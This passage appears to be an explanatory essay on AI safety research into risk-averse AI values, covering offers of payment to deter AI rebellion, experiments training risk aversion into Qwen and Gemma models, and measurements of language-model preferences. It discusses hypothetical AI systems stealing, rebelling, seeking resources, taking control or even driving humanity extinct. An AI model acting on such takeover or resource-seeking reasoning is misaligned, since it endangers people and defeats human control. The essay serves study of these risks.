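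The curve doesn't have to be exactly right. If the 0.01 in the formula were 0.000001, the necessary offer would be about $3.94 million, or roughly $1,000 a day, which could be cheap for the work of a superintelligent system. But a system that is too risk-averse might prefer a 99% chance of stealing $10 to a 51% chance of earning $394.

No payment would stop a system from rebelling if it thought it was more likely to win than to get paid. Thornley and MacAskill hope people could first pay less powerful systems to reveal any bad goals or help make later systems safe.

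The curve is also dangerous because it has an upper limit but no lower limit. An AI system that valued human welfare in this way might try to drive humanity extinct to prevent a tiny risk of something much worse. Thornley and MacAskill therefore advise companies not to combine this kind of risk aversion with a goal of simply maximizing welfare. They prefer AI systems that mainly follow instructions within firm rules.

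### Can training produce this attitude?

Developers can safely train an AI system only on small gambles, but they need it to behave well when the stakes are astronomical. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026) tested whether risk aversion learned at low stakes carries over to much higher ones. They trained Qwen3-8B, a fairly small language model, on low-stakes choices and tested it on choices with vastly larger prizes. The model chose the safe option in about 2% of the astronomical cases before training, and in about 70% after training on worked answers. Other training methods raised the rate to 52% and 39%. This is a large effect across 98 orders of magnitude, but as Zhang and colleagues say, a system that takes the risky option in nearly a third of such cases is not a reliable safeguard.

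In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) wrote short first-person descriptions of a risk-averse agent and trained four models to behave as if they always had such a description in front of them. The training used open-ended situations rather than the menus of numbered gambles in the main test. The two Gemma models learned the character well, and the two Qwen models less well. But on tests that departed from the usual menu format, the best character-trained versions of the Qwen models chose correctly 90% and 95% of the time on average, compared with 46% to 57% for versions trained on worked gambles. For the Gemma models, training on worked gambles did as well or better.

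As side effects of the training, all four models became more inclined to favour immediate rewards, and one Gemma model turned down good bets in every test near the point where a risk-averse agent should switch. The tests also use hypothetical choices. A model that picks a modest payment in them may behave differently when it has a real chance to take control, and nobody can safely test whether it would.

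### Measuring what AI systems already prefer

In 2025 Mazeika and colleagues argued that large language models develop coherent systems of values as they get larger, and that models from different companies come to have similar values. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) describes their method. A model makes many choices between pairs of outcomes, and the researchers fit a score to each outcome so that a larger gap between two scores means the model chooses the higher-scoring outcome more reliably. They then work out exchange rates by finding outcomes with equal scores, such as how many American lives the model values the same as one Japanese life.

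*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) later repeated the first step successfully, fitting such scores to seven models' choices about religion, animals, countries and policy. The scores correctly predicted 94.4% of held-out choices, and 93.7% of those about animals. But the paper also reports that an outcome a model ranks highly may not work as an incentive to change its behaviour.

A model's preferences may also depend on the setting in which it is deployed. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* found that models rank countries differently in different settings. If exchange rates shift in the same way, a single rate between American and Japanese lives describes a model in only one setting. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) found that models' judgments about a described person's preferences do not fit one stable set of dollar values. This is only indirect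 evidence about the models' own preferences, because the judgments concern somebody else's.

A model would rather spare more animals whether it values them linearly or with a ceiling, so even a perfectly consistent ranking wouldn't show which it does. Gambles can help distinguish the two. Given a choice between sparing a million animals for certain and a 1% chance of sparing a billion, a model that maximizes expected value on a linear scale would take the chance, while one with a low enough ceiling would take the million.

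### Do real systems maximize anything?

Heylighen (2026) argues in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* that fears about all-powerful maximizers don't apply to language models. Living things have goals of their own because natural selection favoured those that survived and reproduced. Language models produce text for people and take their goals from users' requests, so on his account they have no drive to survive, dominate or gather resources. They also absorb human values from human writing.

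Heylighen adds that nobody could specify a complete value function for the real world, because too many things interact for any physical computer to compute all the results. He cites the cyberneticist Ross Ashby, who saw reaching a goal as keeping many connected quantities within acceptable limits. A body, for example, keeps its temperature near 37 degrees rather than raising it as high as possible. Such goals can be fully satisfied, so an agent that had only goals like these would have little reason to take over galaxies.

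Thornley and MacAskill agree that real systems can only approximately maximize expected value, and they expect AI preferences to be messy and to depend on context. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* reports that researchers disagree about whether, and to what degree, AI systems have coherent goals. But a system doesn't need to maximize perfectly to be dangerous. The best chess programs can't examine every possible game, yet they beat every human player. An agent that reliably preferred more forests to fewer could cover many planets with forest without finding the best possible arrangement of trees.

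AI systems that don't maximize now might also come closer to maximizing later. Thornley and MacAskill expect training to reinforce a drive for resources, because AI systems need resources to complete many of their tasks. Moorhouse and MacAskill think reflecting with the help of superintelligent AI might lead more people to adopt linear values. They also describe competition in which people who save and invest for the distant future gradually come to own more than those who spend. Similar competitive pressures could act on AI systems if the ones that gathered the most resources could make the most copies of themselves.

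Heylighen's own account somewhat supports this reply. If natural selection gave animals their drive to survive and grow, then selection among AI systems that copy themselves could eventually give them the same drive. His argument is stronger for a chatbot that answers questions and stops than for a population of agents that compete for energy and computers over thousands of years.
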